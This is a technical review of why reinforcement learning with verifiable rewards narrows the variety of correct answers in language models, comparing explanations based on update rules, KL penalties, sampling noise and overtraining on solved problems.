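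SFT minimises KL(target, policy), which forces the policy to cover everything in the target. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises KL(policy, target), which lets the policy settle on one part of the target and so might be expected to cause more forgetting. In simulations by Chen, Razin and colleagues, it did cause more forgetting when the policy was a single bell curve, but less when the policy had two, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. With two curves, reinforcement learning moved the second to the new target and left the first largely intact, while SFT took probability from the first. When they moved the new target further away, reinforcement learning began to forget as well.

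They found a weaker link between KL and forgetting than Shenfeld and colleagues did. Across their smaller models, methods and tasks, the correlation was 0.52 (R² = 0.27). A 1.5B Qwen model trained with GRPO on Countdown had a KL(base, policy) of 34.9 and lost 0.9 points on other tasks. The same model, trained by SFT on its own correct answers to a general-knowledge test, had a KL of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) suggests a reason for such exceptions. It derives a bound on forgetting from the KL divergence on the earlier task's prompts, and a small KL on the new task's prompts does not guarantee that forgetting will be small.

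These figures also show that GRPO ended far from the KL minimum. Raising the success probability from 5 to 90 percent, with all other proportions unchanged, requires a KL(base, policy) of only about 2. On Countdown, GRPO reached 34.9 with the Qwen model and 70.6 with a 1B Llama model, even with a KL penalty, while SFT reached 847 and 1,255. If these are totals over whole answers, as their size suggests, GRPO stayed close only by comparison with SFT. Much of GRPO's excess over the minimum may come from changes in style or in incorrect answers, so it is not evidence of collapse.

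### Closeness and retention are not variety

A policy can stay fairly close to the base model and still lose most of its variety. If J is the policy's success probability, KL(policy, base) is the sum of three terms: a term for the change in success probability, J times the KL between the policy's and the base model's conditional distributions over correct answers, and (1 − J) times the same KL for incorrect answers. Only the second term concerns variety among correct answers.

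In the five-answer example at 99 percent success, a policy that keeps the base model's proportions among the correct answers has a KL(policy, base) of 0.64. Plain gradient ascent reaches a policy with a KL of 0.90, which divides the correct probability into shares of about 4, 79 and 17 percent. A policy whose only correct answer is answer 1 has a KL of 2.23. Comparing only the last two values would suggest that gradient ascent stays close to the base model, even though it puts 79 percent of the correct probability on one answer.

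The old-task benchmarks in both studies measure whether a model still answers correctly, not how many methods it can use. A model could therefore lose all but one of its methods and keep its full score, as long as the remaining method worked.

### Natural gradients keep the proportions fixed

Some analyses do find that reinforcement learning preserves the proportions among correct answers. They differ from the analysis behind the drift in how they measure the size of a step. Plain gradient ascent measures it by how far the parameters move, and natural gradient ascent by how far the policy's probabilities move, using a local version of the KL divergence. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) writes out both rules for a policy with one logit per answer. Under the plain gradient, a logit changes at the rate p_i(r_i − J), and under the natural gradient at the rate r_i − J. Without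 the factor p_i, the probabilities follow

dp_i/dt = p_i(r_i − J)

Barzdukas and colleagues identify this as the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, in which a type spreads if it does better than average. All correct answers have r_i = 1, so they grow at the same proportional rate, 1 − J, which keeps their ratios constant. In the five-answer example, the success probability follows dJ/dt = J(1 − J). It reaches 90 percent after 2.2 units of time and 99 percent after 4.6, while the correct answers keep their relative shares of 20, 44 and 36 percent.

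Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, obtain both results for the same problem. With plain softmax logits, the correct answer that starts with the highest probability comes to dominate the others. If each update instead maximises the expected advantage minus a KL penalty for leaving the current policy, it multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. They call the second case GRPO with KL regularisation, but the penalty is for distance from the previous step's policy, not from the base model. The result also requires solving each update exactly over whole distributions. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, prove that such an ideal update preserves the proportions among correct answers for either direction of the KL divergence.

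The disagreement is therefore about how parameters determine probabilities, not about the reward. Neither rule describes real training exactly, because both forgetting studies used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients, and because a language model uses the same parameters for all its answers.

Zhou and Li's Countdown measurements are hard to reconcile with fixed proportions. If the proportions stayed fixed, every correct solution to a puzzle would become more probable as the success probability rose. In their PPO run, the opening tokens of known solutions became far less probable as accuracy rose. However, they measured this on held-out puzzles, where the replicator equation may not apply, and the result does not distinguish systematic drift from random loss.

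### How noise alone can remove answers

In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) model GRPO with the natural gradient and find that the ratios between the probabilities of correct answers stay constant on average. But if sampling noise changes a ratio, nothing restores it, so the ratios change at random until a few answers have nearly all the probability. Population geneticists call the same process genetic drift, in which a gene variant can disappear by chance even if it is as good as the others.

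A simplified version of condition-and-refit shows how this works. Suppose the trainer starts from the filtered model in the five-answer example, and in each round draws 8 correct answers and refits the policy to their exact proportions. Answer 1 has a 20 percent share, so there is a 17 percent chance that it is missing from the first sample, in which case it never returns. Each answer's share stays the same on average, but the expected PCMD, the chance that two correct answers differ, falls by one eighth in every round. After ten rounds it has dropped from 0.64 to 0.17. Eventually only one answer remains, and each answer's chance of being that one equals its initial share.

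Smaller steps weaken this effect. If the policy moves only a tenth of the way towards each sample, a hundred steps cover the same total distance as ten full refits, but the expected PCMD is still 0.56. Larger groups also weaken it. Rad and colleagues calculate that the fluctuations shrink in proportion to 1/√G for groups of G rollouts. Groups in which every rollout is correct produce no reward update, so the noise also shrinks as the policy approaches perfect accuracy.

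Huang and colleagues call this loss "variance accumulation" and prove a version of it for self-distillation, in which a model trains on all its own answers, right or wrong. The average update is zero because all answers are treated equally, but individual updates still change the model at random. These changes lower the expected entropy if entropy is a concave function of the parameters along each possible update, because a step in one direction then loses more entropy than the opposite step gains.

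With two answers and one logit each, that condition fails once the likelier answer's probability exceeds about 82 percent. Beyond that point, small random steps raise the expected entropy, so the theorem can explain why variety starts to fall, but not why it would vanish. Under the natural gradient, the argument doesn't need this condition, because the answers' probabilities stay constant on average and entropy is always a concave function of them.

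In an experiment with a 1.7B Qwen model, Huang and colleagues reversed the sign and penalised every answer the model sampled. Common answers received the most penalties, which should spread the probability out. Entropy rose in most steps but fell sharply in a few, as they had predicted. Their evidence for reinforcement learning itself is less direct. Entropy fell more slowly when they used baselines that reduce gradient noise, while the final training reward was similar.

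They point out that total entropy is an unreliable measure here because it can fall just because accuracy rises. Suppose a model's correct answers have an entropy of 20 and its incorrect ones an entropy of 60. Raising the success probability from 20 to 80 percent lowers the weighted average from 52 to 28, even if the relative probabilities of the correct answers stay the same.

To control those shares directly, they added a penalty on the KL divergence between the trained and base models' distributions over correct answers only. This preserved entropy among correct answers at a higher reward than an ordinary KL penalty allowed. Without any penalty, models did well on problems similar to the training set but collapsed on a much harder set. The new penalty's effect implies that GRPO alone had not kept the base model's proportions among correct answers.

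### A measurement that could decide

The explanations imply different changes in each correct answer's probability. To test them directly, researchers could sample correct answers to training problems from the base model, train several copies of it with different random seeds, and compare each answer's probability before and after training. The expected results for the five-answer example at 99 percent success are as follows.

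| Process | Probability relative to the base model (answers 1, 2, 3) | Across random seeds | With larger groups or smaller steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient, no noise | 1.98, 1.98, 1.98 | Same result | No change |
| Natural gradient with noise | About 1.98 each on average, but scattered | Different answers win | Less loss of variety |
| Plain gradient, no noise | 0.39, 3.55, 0.95 | Answer 2 always wins | No change |

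Repeated runs can help show whether noise alone determines which answer wins. Lochab and colleagues ran a toy experiment with one logit per answer, and in the two cases with unequal starting shares, the initial leader won all ten runs across the two cases. If noise alone had determined the winners, each answer's chance of winning would have equaled its starting share, and leaders starting at 57 and 41 percent would have won every run with a probability of about 0.0007.

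In a language model, the comparison should use methods of solution rather than exact texts, because wording alone can greatly change an answer's probability. Tasks like those in ModeBench, where the verifier also identifies the solution, would allow this. The test should also include problems where the method the base model uses most often is not the one that succeeds most often, because natural gradients preserve proportions only between methods that succeed equally often.

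## The view that the KL penalty decides, and decides badly

A KL penalty towards the base model gives the training objective a single best policy, so in principle it determines the optimum that a binary reward leaves undetermined. Critics doubt that this preserves diversity. Dymetman argues that the penalty defines a good target policy, but that language models usually cannot represent it and training then collapses onto a few answers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the target itself is often narrow, so even perfect optimisation would produce a narrow policy.

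### The best policy under a penalty

Let a(y) be the base model's probability for answer y and R(y) its reward. Moving the reward inside the logarithm of the KL divergence turns the penalised objective into

−β E[ log( π(y) / (a(y) e^(R(y)/β)) ) ], with y sampled from π

The expression a(y) e^(R(y)/β) does not sum to one over all answers. Dividing it by its total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

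p_β(y) = a(y) e^(R(y)/β) / Z

The objective then equals

β log Z − β KL(π, p_β)

The first term is the same for every policy, so maximising the penalised objective means minimising the reverse KL to p_β. This divergence is zero only if π equals p_β, so p_β is the only optimum. If the model can represent only some policies, the best of them is the one with the smallest reverse KL to p_β.

With a right-or-wrong reward, the optimum multiplies the probability of every correct answer by e^(1/β) and then rescales all the answers to sum to one. In the five-answer example with β = 0.45, this factor is 9.2, and the optimum is (0.18, 0.40, 0.32, 0.05, 0.05). The success probability rises from 50 to 90 percent, but the shares among correct answers are still 20, 44 and 36 percent. They would be the same at any positive β, because every correct answer gets the same factor. β only determines how much probability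 the incorrect answers keep. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the filtered model. At exactly zero, the penalty disappears and all fully correct policies tie again.

How close the optimum p_β comes to the filtered model depends on the direction of the KL divergence. If p_β has success probability μ, it gives each correct answer μ times the probability that the filtered model gives it. The forward KL, KL(filtered, p_β), is therefore log(1/μ), which is 0.11 at 90 percent success and 0.01 at 99 percent, and tends to zero as μ approaches 1. The reverse KL is infinite at every positive β, because p_β still gives incorrect answers some probability. Dymetman concludes that no choice of β lets a trainer aim at the filtered model with the reverse KL. The forward KL is finite and can serve as a training objective, and some of the proposals discussed later use it.

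### What the weight means

The formula for the optimum also links β to a success rate. If the base model solves a problem with probability A, the optimum solves it with probability μ when

1/β = log( μ / (1 − μ) ) + log( (1 − A) / A )

Dymetman uses this to show that β means little on its own. The second column gives the weight for a target of 90 percent success, and the third shows the result of using the first of these weights in every case.

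| Base success | β for 90% success | Success at the optimum with β = 0.23 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.23 | 90% |
| 50% | 0.45 | 98.7% |
| 90% | infinite | 99.9% |

The weight is infinite in the last row because the base model already succeeds 90 percent of the time, so the policy should not move at all. Dymetman compares base models of different strength, but the same applies to easy and hard problems within one training run, which normally share one β. Dymetman suggests choosing a success rate instead of choosing β directly, estimating A from a sample of the base model's answers, and calculating β from the two.

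The weights in common use are far smaller than those in the table. With the β of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath* and a right-or-wrong reward, the factor e^(1/β) is about 70 billion. Even on a problem that the base model solves once in a million tries, the optimal policy would succeed more than 99.99 percent of the time. Real runs end with far lower success rates, so they stop long before reaching the policy that the penalty defines.

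### How little the tie-break is worth

Among policies that are always right, the penalty ranks those closer to the base model higher, but the difference is small. In the five-answer example at β = 0.001, the KL values of 0.69 and 2.30 given earlier become penalties of 0.0007 for the filtered model and 0.0023 for the policy that always gives answer 1, so the filtered model scores 0.0016 higher. A slightly higher success probability outweighs this difference. For example, a policy that is right 99.9 percent of the time, always with answer 1, scores higher than one that is right 99.7 percent of the time and keeps the base model's proportions among correct answers.

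Sinha and colleagues describe the penalty as a force that merely opposes the collapse caused by maximising expected reward and that needs careful tuning. The equations for a policy with one logit per answer show how strong it would have to be. The penalty adds the following term to the gradient for logit i:

−β p_i ( log(p_i / a_i) − KL(π, a) )

The KL penalty lowers the probability of answers that have gained more than average relative to the base model. In the five-answer example, answer 2 keeps gaining on answer 1 under plain gradient ascent. To stop this at 90 percent success, β would have to be about 0.16. It would have to be 0.021 at 99 percent and 0.0045 at 99.9 percent. With β = 0.001, answer 2 would therefore still be gaining at 99.9 percent success, when it already has about 94 percent of the probability on correct answers. The penalty would eventually restore the filtered proportions,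 because they are optimal, but the recovery would be slow because its speed is proportional to β.

So a run with a small penalty can pass through a collapsed policy before reaching a varied one, and a trainer who stops when accuracy levels off would see only the collapsed one. This argument assumes that the policy can represent every distribution.

### When the model cannot represent the target

Dymetman drops that assumption. A language model writes one token at a time, and reproducing the filtered model requires the right probability at every step. That probability is the base model's own probability for the token, multiplied by

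(chance that the base model finishes correctly after this token) / (chance before it)

To match the filtered model, the policy would have to account for how every possible next token changes the base model's chance of success. Dymetman cites proofs that, for some simple verifiers, no standard autoregressive model (one that generates text token by token) can do this. Concentrating on one correct answer is much easier, since the policy only needs to learn one token at each position.

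The second part of the argument is about what happens when β is small. For two policies π and π′ with success probabilities μ and μ′, the difference between their penalised objectives is

(μ′ − μ) − β ( KL(π′, a) − KL(π, a) )

Suppose the model can represent only two policies in the five-answer example. The first has a success probability of 0.93 and keeps the base model's proportions among correct answers. The second is (0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01), which succeeds with probability 0.98 but mostly gives answer 3. Their KL divergences from the base model are 0.44 and 1.22, respectively. At any β below about 0.064, the second policy scores higher, although it is much further from the filtered model. Dymetman expects the most accurate policies a language model can represent to be narrow like this one, so a small β should lead to collapse. Dymetman calls this a qualitative prediction, not a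 formal guarantee.

Dymetman illustrated this with the three-digit task mentioned earlier (digits 0 to 2, first equal to last). Of the 27 sequences, 9 are correct. The base model uses all earlier digits and succeeds about 35 percent of the time. The trained policy is a bigram model, which chooses each digit based only on the one before it, so it cannot compare the third digit with the first. With so few sequences, Dymetman could compute every gradient exactly and rule out sampling noise. Training ran for 8,000 steps at each β.

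| β | Entropy | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The entropy was about 3.1 near the base model and about 2.0 for the filtered model. Dymetman also measured total variation distance, the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. At small β, the trained policy was 0.67 away from the filtered model, while a search over bigram policies found one only 0.37 away. Eight other randomly generated base models gave similar results. At β = 0.02, the policies trained from them had an average success rate of 99.6 percent and an average distance of 0.70 from the filtered model. Their entropy averaged 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.27, so the degree of collapse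 varied considerably.

The bigram model's limits explain part of this result. A bigram policy that is always right can use at most three of the nine correct sequences. It chooses the third digit based only on the second, so to avoid mistakes it must pair each middle digit with one fixed first digit and one fixed last digit. More varied policies therefore make mistakes. The bigram policy with the smallest forward KL to the filtered model succeeds only 39 percent of the time.

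The limits do not explain the last step, from three sequences to one. A bigram policy that always copies the previous digit writes only 000, 111 and 222, in any proportions, and is always right. The filtered model gives these three sequences about 51 percent of its probability and, judging by the final distance of 0.67, gives 000 about 33 percent. If the copying policy keeps the base model's proportions, its KL from the base model is log(0.51/0.33) ≈ 0.44 lower than that of the policy that always writes 000. The copying policy therefore has a higher penalised objective at every β, so gradient ascent did not find the best bigram policy when it settled on 000. It came close at β = 0.2, where it produced 000, 111 and 222 in roughly the base model's proportions.

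This part of the collapse comes from the training path. So did the collapse of Dymetman's full model, described earlier, which could represent the filtered model exactly. The bigram experiment also differs from RLVR because the bigram model cannot represent its base model, whereas a policy in RLVR starts as an exact copy of its base model.

### Is the reverse KL at fault, or the target?

Dymetman blames the reverse KL for the collapse of limited models. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) also criticises it as "mode-seeking", meaning that a policy that minimises it tends to settle on one part of the target instead of covering all of it. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this tendency depends on the policy being restricted, for example to a single bell curve. A policy flexible enough to match the target exactly brings both the forward and reverse KL to zero when it does so. They regard language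 models as this flexible, so they ask what the target looks like.

Their main tool is the ratio between two answers under the penalised optimum:

p_β(y₁) / p_β(y₂) = ( a(y₁) / a(y₂) ) × e^((R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β)

If the rewards differ, a small β makes the target extremely narrow. With β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as an alternative that has the same probability under the base model. Such differences among correct answers come from additions like the earlier length penalty, under which answer 1 earned 0.01 more than answer 2. At β = 0.001, the optimum makes answer 1 about 10,000 times as likely as answer 2, although the base model gives answer 2 more than twice as often. At β = 0.04, answer 2 remains more likely. Reward differences hardly affect the target when they are much smaller than β, but dominate it when they are several times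 larger.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same optimum. It proves that p_β gives every answer a positive probability and infers that a KL penalty prevents collapse. But a positive probability can be as small as one in 10⁴³, so the proof rules out only policies that give some answers zero probability.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the formula on a policy with 100 separate logits. Two answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the reference model made the first about 6.7 times as likely as the second. The formula predicts that the optimum switches from the first to the second when β falls below 0.132. In the simulation, the switch came between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. The policy started from a uniform distribution, so the result shows that a flexible policy can reach its target, but not that it would do so if it started from the reference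 model.

When two correct answers have equal rewards, the exponential is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the base model. GX-Chen and colleagues also count this as a form of collapse. They define a varied ("multimodal") policy as one that gives every high-reward answer a high probability, and the penalised optimum leaves a rare correct answer rare relative to the others. Lowering β does not change the ratio. If a base model gives one of two correct solutions 99 times as often as the other, so does the filtered model.

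But a policy that keeps the base model's proportions loses no variety. PCMD, the chance that two correct answers are different solutions, would be 0.02 in this case both before and after training, so a target with these proportions cannot explain the fall in PCMD that d'Aliberti and colleagues measured. The claim that collapse follows from correctly solving the training problem therefore holds when rewards are unequal, but it does not explain the losses measured with equal rewards.

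Their own language-model experiment illustrates the difference. They asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random whole number, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally if the format was right. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty ended up giving only one number. Most settled on 1, which the base model also favoured. The penalised optimum would give 1 almost every time only if the base model already did, and such a base model could not explain the runs that settled on 2.

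GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward so that the target becomes uniform over the correct answers. They add β log(a(z)/a(y)) to the reward for each correct answer y, where z is the correct answer in the batch that the base model finds most likely. In the five-answer example at β = 0.04, answer 1 would earn 1.03, answer 2 would earn 1.00 and answer 3 would earn 1.01. With this change, many runs on the number task learned to write 1 and 2 about equally often.

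They also work out what happens if the trainer penalises the forward KL, KL(base, policy), instead. The optimum is then

π(y) = β a(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. All correct answers have the same denominator, so they again keep the base model's proportions. The difference is in the errors. At β = 0.04 in the five-answer example, this optimum still fails about 2 percent of the time, while the optimum with the reverse KL fails about once in 70 billion tries. Reversing the penalty therefore does not change which correct answers a flexible policy should favour. The published version of the paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), puts it more carefully than the first: the penalty determines both the target and the divergence that training implicitly minimises. Penalising the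 forward KL to the base model is also different from minimising the forward KL to the filtered model, which leaves the reward out of the objective once the verifier has defined the target.

### Correct answers that the trainer never samples

The formula for the optimum assumes that the objective includes the reward of every answer. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) keeps the KL penalty but drops this assumption. In its model, the trainer samples a set of answers from the base model and gives a reward of 1 to the correct answers in the sample and 0 to all other answers. The optimum then multiplies the probabilities of only those correct sampled answers by e^(1/β). After normalization, correct answers outside the sample lose probability just as incorrect ones do.

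If the trainer draws 8 answers in the five-answer example, answer 1 has a 43 percent chance of being absent, answer 2 a 14 percent chance, and answer 3 a 20 percent chance. Suppose only answer 1 is absent. At small β, the shares of answers 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 55 and 45 percent, and PCMD falls from 0.64 to 0.50. Gai and colleagues call this selection bias. They prove that, of two correct answers, the one more likely under the base model is at least as likely to gain from training.

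They also describe a "reinforcement bias", in which an answer gains probability in proportion to its probability under the base model. They present this as a second cause of sharpening, but it doesn't change the correct answers' relative shares, so only selection bias can reduce variety among them. For example, when the filtered model doubles the probabilities of answers 1 and 2 from 0.10 and 0.22 to 0.20 and 0.44, answer 2 gains more in absolute terms, but the ratio between them stays the same.

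Selection bias can occur without a limited model or a faulty update rule, and it weakens with more samples. With 64 draws, answer 1 would be absent only 0.1 percent of the time. In ordinary RLVR, however, the trainer samples again after every update, so it can still find an answer it missed at first. This model samples only once, which makes each miss permanent and overstates the effect, although later policies may produce the missing answer less often.

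Gai and colleagues propose subtracting γ log a(y) from the reward of correct answers only. If the trainer knows all the rewards, the shares at the optimum become proportional to a(y)^(1 − γ/β). With γ at half of β, the shares in the example are 26, 39 and 35 percent. With γ equal to β, they are uniform, which is also the target GX-Chen and colleagues chose. Gai and colleagues also state a theorem that this change gives at least as much accuracy and diversity as a bonus on all answers, but the printed inequality for diversity is reversed for the measure they define.

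### Where the authors differ

All three groups accept the formula for the penalised optimum, but they disagree first about what share of the probability each correct answer should get. Dymetman treats the base model's proportions as the ideal and any departure from them as a failure. GX-Chen and colleagues and Gai and colleagues want rare correct answers to gain on common ones, so a policy that reached Dymetman's ideal would still disappoint them. Measuring collapse cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about values, or about how much to trust the base model's proportions.

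The other disagreement is about what narrows the policy, and the explanations lead to different predictions. If the target is responsible, changing β should not change the shares as long as all correct answers earn the same reward. If the model's limits are responsible, as Dymetman proposes, a smaller β should make the policy narrower, and more samples should not help. If selection bias is responsible, more samples should help at any β. If the drift towards likelier answers is responsible, a smaller β should again make the policy narrower, because the force opposing the drift is weaker. Comparing β values therefore cannot separate the drift from Dymetman's explanation. Starting with a large β and lowering it gradually might, since starting from a larger β weakened the collapse in Dymetman's full model, which had no such limits.

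Misspecification is not a plausible cause in the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, because a 3-billion-parameter model can certainly represent a policy that sometimes writes 1 and sometimes 2. In the runs that settled on 2, the model stopped writing the number that the base model wrote more often. This contradicts the penalised target and is the opposite of what selection bias tends to produce. Chance differences between batches, enlarged by later updates, would explain these runs. Misspecification remains possible for long mathematical solutions, where matching the filtered model is much harder.

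### What the implemented penalties compute

Comparisons across β are informative only if the code applies the intended penalty, and often it does not. Trainers estimate the KL divergence from sampled tokens, and an estimate that is right on average can have the wrong gradient. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) reports this error in several open-source projects and papers. Changing the policy changes both the estimate for each token and how often each token appears. If the trainer adds the estimate to the loss and differentiates it, the gradient includes only the first effect, and if it subtracts the estimate from the reward, the gradient includes only the second.

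In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) worked out the consequences for two common estimators, K1 and K3. Let u be the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's. K1 is −log u, and K3 is the GRPO estimate given earlier, u − log u − 1. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with each combination.

| Estimator | Place | Average gradient | Result in training |
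|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | The true reverse KL | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| K3 | Reward | The true reverse KL minus a token-level forward KL | Accuracy collapses |
| K3 | Loss (as in GRPO) | A token-level forward KL | Stable |

Using K1 in the loss adds noise to the updates but has no effect on average, because the expected value of ∇ log π is zero. This is also why a trainer can subtract a baseline from the reward. Using K3 in the reward is worse, because subtracting it pushes the policy away from the reference model.

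When K3 is used in the loss, its gradient is −u ∇ log π plus a term that averages to zero. The factor u, the base model's probability for a token divided by the policy's, turns an average over the policy's tokens into an average over the base model's tokens. This gives the gradient of the forward KL, KL(base, policy), for the next token after each prefix the policy has written. Standard GRPO with a penalty therefore does not minimise the reverse KL to the base model, so the reverse KL's mode-seeking character cannot directly explain why such runs collapse.

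The two penalties also differ in how well they protect a rare answer. If each answer in the five-answer example is a single token, GRPO's penalty adds −β(p_i − a_i) to the gradient for logit i. When an answer has almost disappeared, this term still raises its logit at a rate of nearly β a_i, whereas the true reverse KL's term shrinks toward zero with the answer's probability. The table gives the β that would stop answer 2 from gaining on answer 1 at three points on the path of plain gradient ascent.

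| Success probability | True reverse KL | GRPO's penalty, plain rewards | GRPO's penalty, standardised rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.12 |
| 99.9% | 0.0045 | 0.0011 | 0.036 |

The last column is higher because GRPO divides the rewards, but not the penalty, by the rewards' standard deviation. This standard deviation is small when the success rate is close to 100 percent, so the division strengthens the drift relative to the penalty. With large groups, a penalty weight of 0.04 would stop the drift only at about 99.9 percent success. With groups of 8, most groups at 99 percent success are entirely correct and give no reward update, so the weight needed to stop the drift there falls from 0.12 to about 0.03.

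In longer answers, GRPO's penalty applies only after prefixes that the policy still generates. It should preserve a method's first token better than its later ones, because every answer has a first token but the policy may stop generating the prefixes that lead to the later ones. Zhou and Li found that most of the diversity loss on Countdown occurs at the start of the answer. A GRPO run with a penalty should therefore keep more openings than the same run without one.

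Shah and colleagues found that K1 in the reward led to higher accuracy than K3 in the loss. For Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.05, the average relative gain was 6 percent on mathematics and 19 percent on college science questions. Smaller KL weights gave higher accuracy with either method. The experiments measured average accuracy, not coverage, so they do not show which penalty preserves more solutions. Entropy was lower with K1 in the reward, and forward KL from the base model was lower with K3 in the loss. Both findings fit the table, though entropy can also fall because accuracy rises. K1 in the reward, which has the correct gradient, may therefore be better for accuracy but worse for variety.

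## The view that the loss comes from which problems are trained and for how long

The explanations so far describe how probability moves among the correct answers to one problem. Pass@k on that problem depends only on their total probability, so coverage can fall only if success drops almost to zero on some other problem. Several groups argue that this happens because training keeps updating the model on problems it can already solve, which lowers its success on others.

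### Updates on problems the model already solves

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) call a problem saturated for a metric if raising its success probability would hardly improve that metric. They call further updates on such a problem overtraining. For pass@256, the gain per unit of success probability J is 256(1 − J)^255, which falls from 256 at J = 0 to about 4 × 10⁻¹³ at J = 1/8.

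A trainer who samples 8 rollouts per problem can only estimate J from the number of successes. One success suggests J = 1/8, and at that rate the probability of 256 failures in a row is about 10⁻¹⁵. Yuan and colleagues conclude that when a problem has even one success, its pass@256 is already close to the maximum, although its pass@1 could still rise a long way.

The figure of 10⁻¹⁵ is too low, because a problem with a much lower J can also produce one lucky success. Yuan and colleagues allow for this by averaging over all possible values of J, treating them as equally likely beforehand. On that assumption, the expected pass@256 after one success in eight is 99.9 percent, so the conclusion still holds. After no successes in eight, it would be 96.6 percent, which is too high for hard problems. On three held-out benchmarks, their base model failed all 256 tries on 265 of 976 problems.

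They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs (full passes through the training set), without a KL penalty. The share of problems with 7 or 8 correct rollouts grew from 16 to 64 percent. After the fifth epoch, success on the training problems rose from 69 to 77 percent, while accuracy on MATH500 stayed at about 72 percent. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on OlympiadBench and Minerva rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. Yue and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their long run, where most of the coverage loss came after step 150.

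Saturation explains why these later updates do not help, since raising a problem's success probability from 1/8 to 0.9 leaves its pass@256 at practically 100 percent. It does not explain why they do harm. Yuan and colleagues attribute the harm to each update's tendency to favour answers that are already likely. Their account therefore builds on the update-rule view, adding that the drift continues on problems where it can no longer increase coverage.

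### What happens when training skips the solved problems

To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained separate models, each only on problems with a particular number of successes (0, 1, 4 or 8) in the current group of 8. Training on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes tended to lower it, with larger declines at higher counts.

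In GRPO, a group with no successes gives no gradient, so this experiment needed a different update. It used rewards of +1 and −1 without comparing rollouts within the group, and gave correct answers 0.3 times the normal weight. This update lowers the probability of every sampled answer in an all-wrong group and raises it in an all-correct group. The four models therefore differed in the mix of rewards and penalties as well as in the difficulty of their problems. Penalising sampled answers spreads probability over alternatives, which could raise pass@256 by itself.

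The proposed method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), weights each problem by its estimated value for pass@16. When each success count is equally common, problems with no successes get 67 percent of the weight and those with one success get 23 percent. Problems with four or more successes get none. The table compares BBG with simpler changes to the same recipe. All numbers are percentages.

| Training | OlympiadBench pass@1 | OlympiadBench pass@256 | Minerva pass@1 | Minerva pass@256 |
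|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28.5 | 78.5 | 24.4 | 80.9 |
| All problems, 20 epochs | 38.5 | 73.7 | 38.9 | 77.9 |
| All problems, 5 epochs | 36.3 | 77.4 | 36.0 | 79.4 |
| Skipping problems with 6 or more successes | 37.9 | 77.2 | 35.0 | 80.8 |
| BBG | 37.1 | 78.5 | 37.1 | 81.1 |

Stopping early recovers much of the lost coverage but lowers accuracy by two or three points. BBG recovers all of the lost coverage, with a similar drop in accuracy. On AIME 2025, BBG also raised pass@256 from 53.3 to 63.3 percent, a gain of three problems. Each row comes from a single training run, and on Minerva, which has 272 problems, a difference of one point is about three problems.

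None of these methods changes how the reward treats two correct answers to the same problem. But skipping solved problems also removes the updates that would have concentrated probability on one correct answer, so the methods' success doesn't show whether the division of probability among correct answers matters for coverage.

Yuan and colleagues also argue that falling coverage can hide new abilities. Of the 265 held-out problems that the base model never solved in 256 tries, the trained model solved 70 after two epochs and 38 after twenty. By the end of the run, it failed on 152 of the 711 problems the base model had solved. Sampling noise accounts for some of these changes, since a problem solved once in 256 tries can easily go unsolved in the next 256. If noise were the only cause, a shift from zero successes to at least five would be as common as the reverse. After twenty epochs there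 were 3 such gains and 32 such losses, which is convincing evidence of loss but weak evidence of lasting new abilities.

### Interference between problems

The missing step is negative interference, the case described earlier in which an update on one problem lowers success on another. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, start from a first-order approximation. If the trainer updates on answer y to problem x with advantage A and learning rate η, the log-probability of answer y′ to problem x′ changes by about

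η A × [ ∇ log π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y′ | x′) ]

The dot product compares the parameter changes that would make each answer more likely. Reinforcing y makes y′ more likely if the dot product is positive and less likely if it is negative.

To measure it, they collected answers from the base model and tracked how training changed the log-probabilities of the correct ones. They used about 40,000 mathematics problems and three models with 1.5B to 7B parameters. In the run they analysed in detail, these log-probabilities fell during training, and pass@256 dropped below the base model's after about 300 steps. Across pairs of checkpoints, pass@128 tended to drop more when the log-probabilities of known correct answers dropped more.

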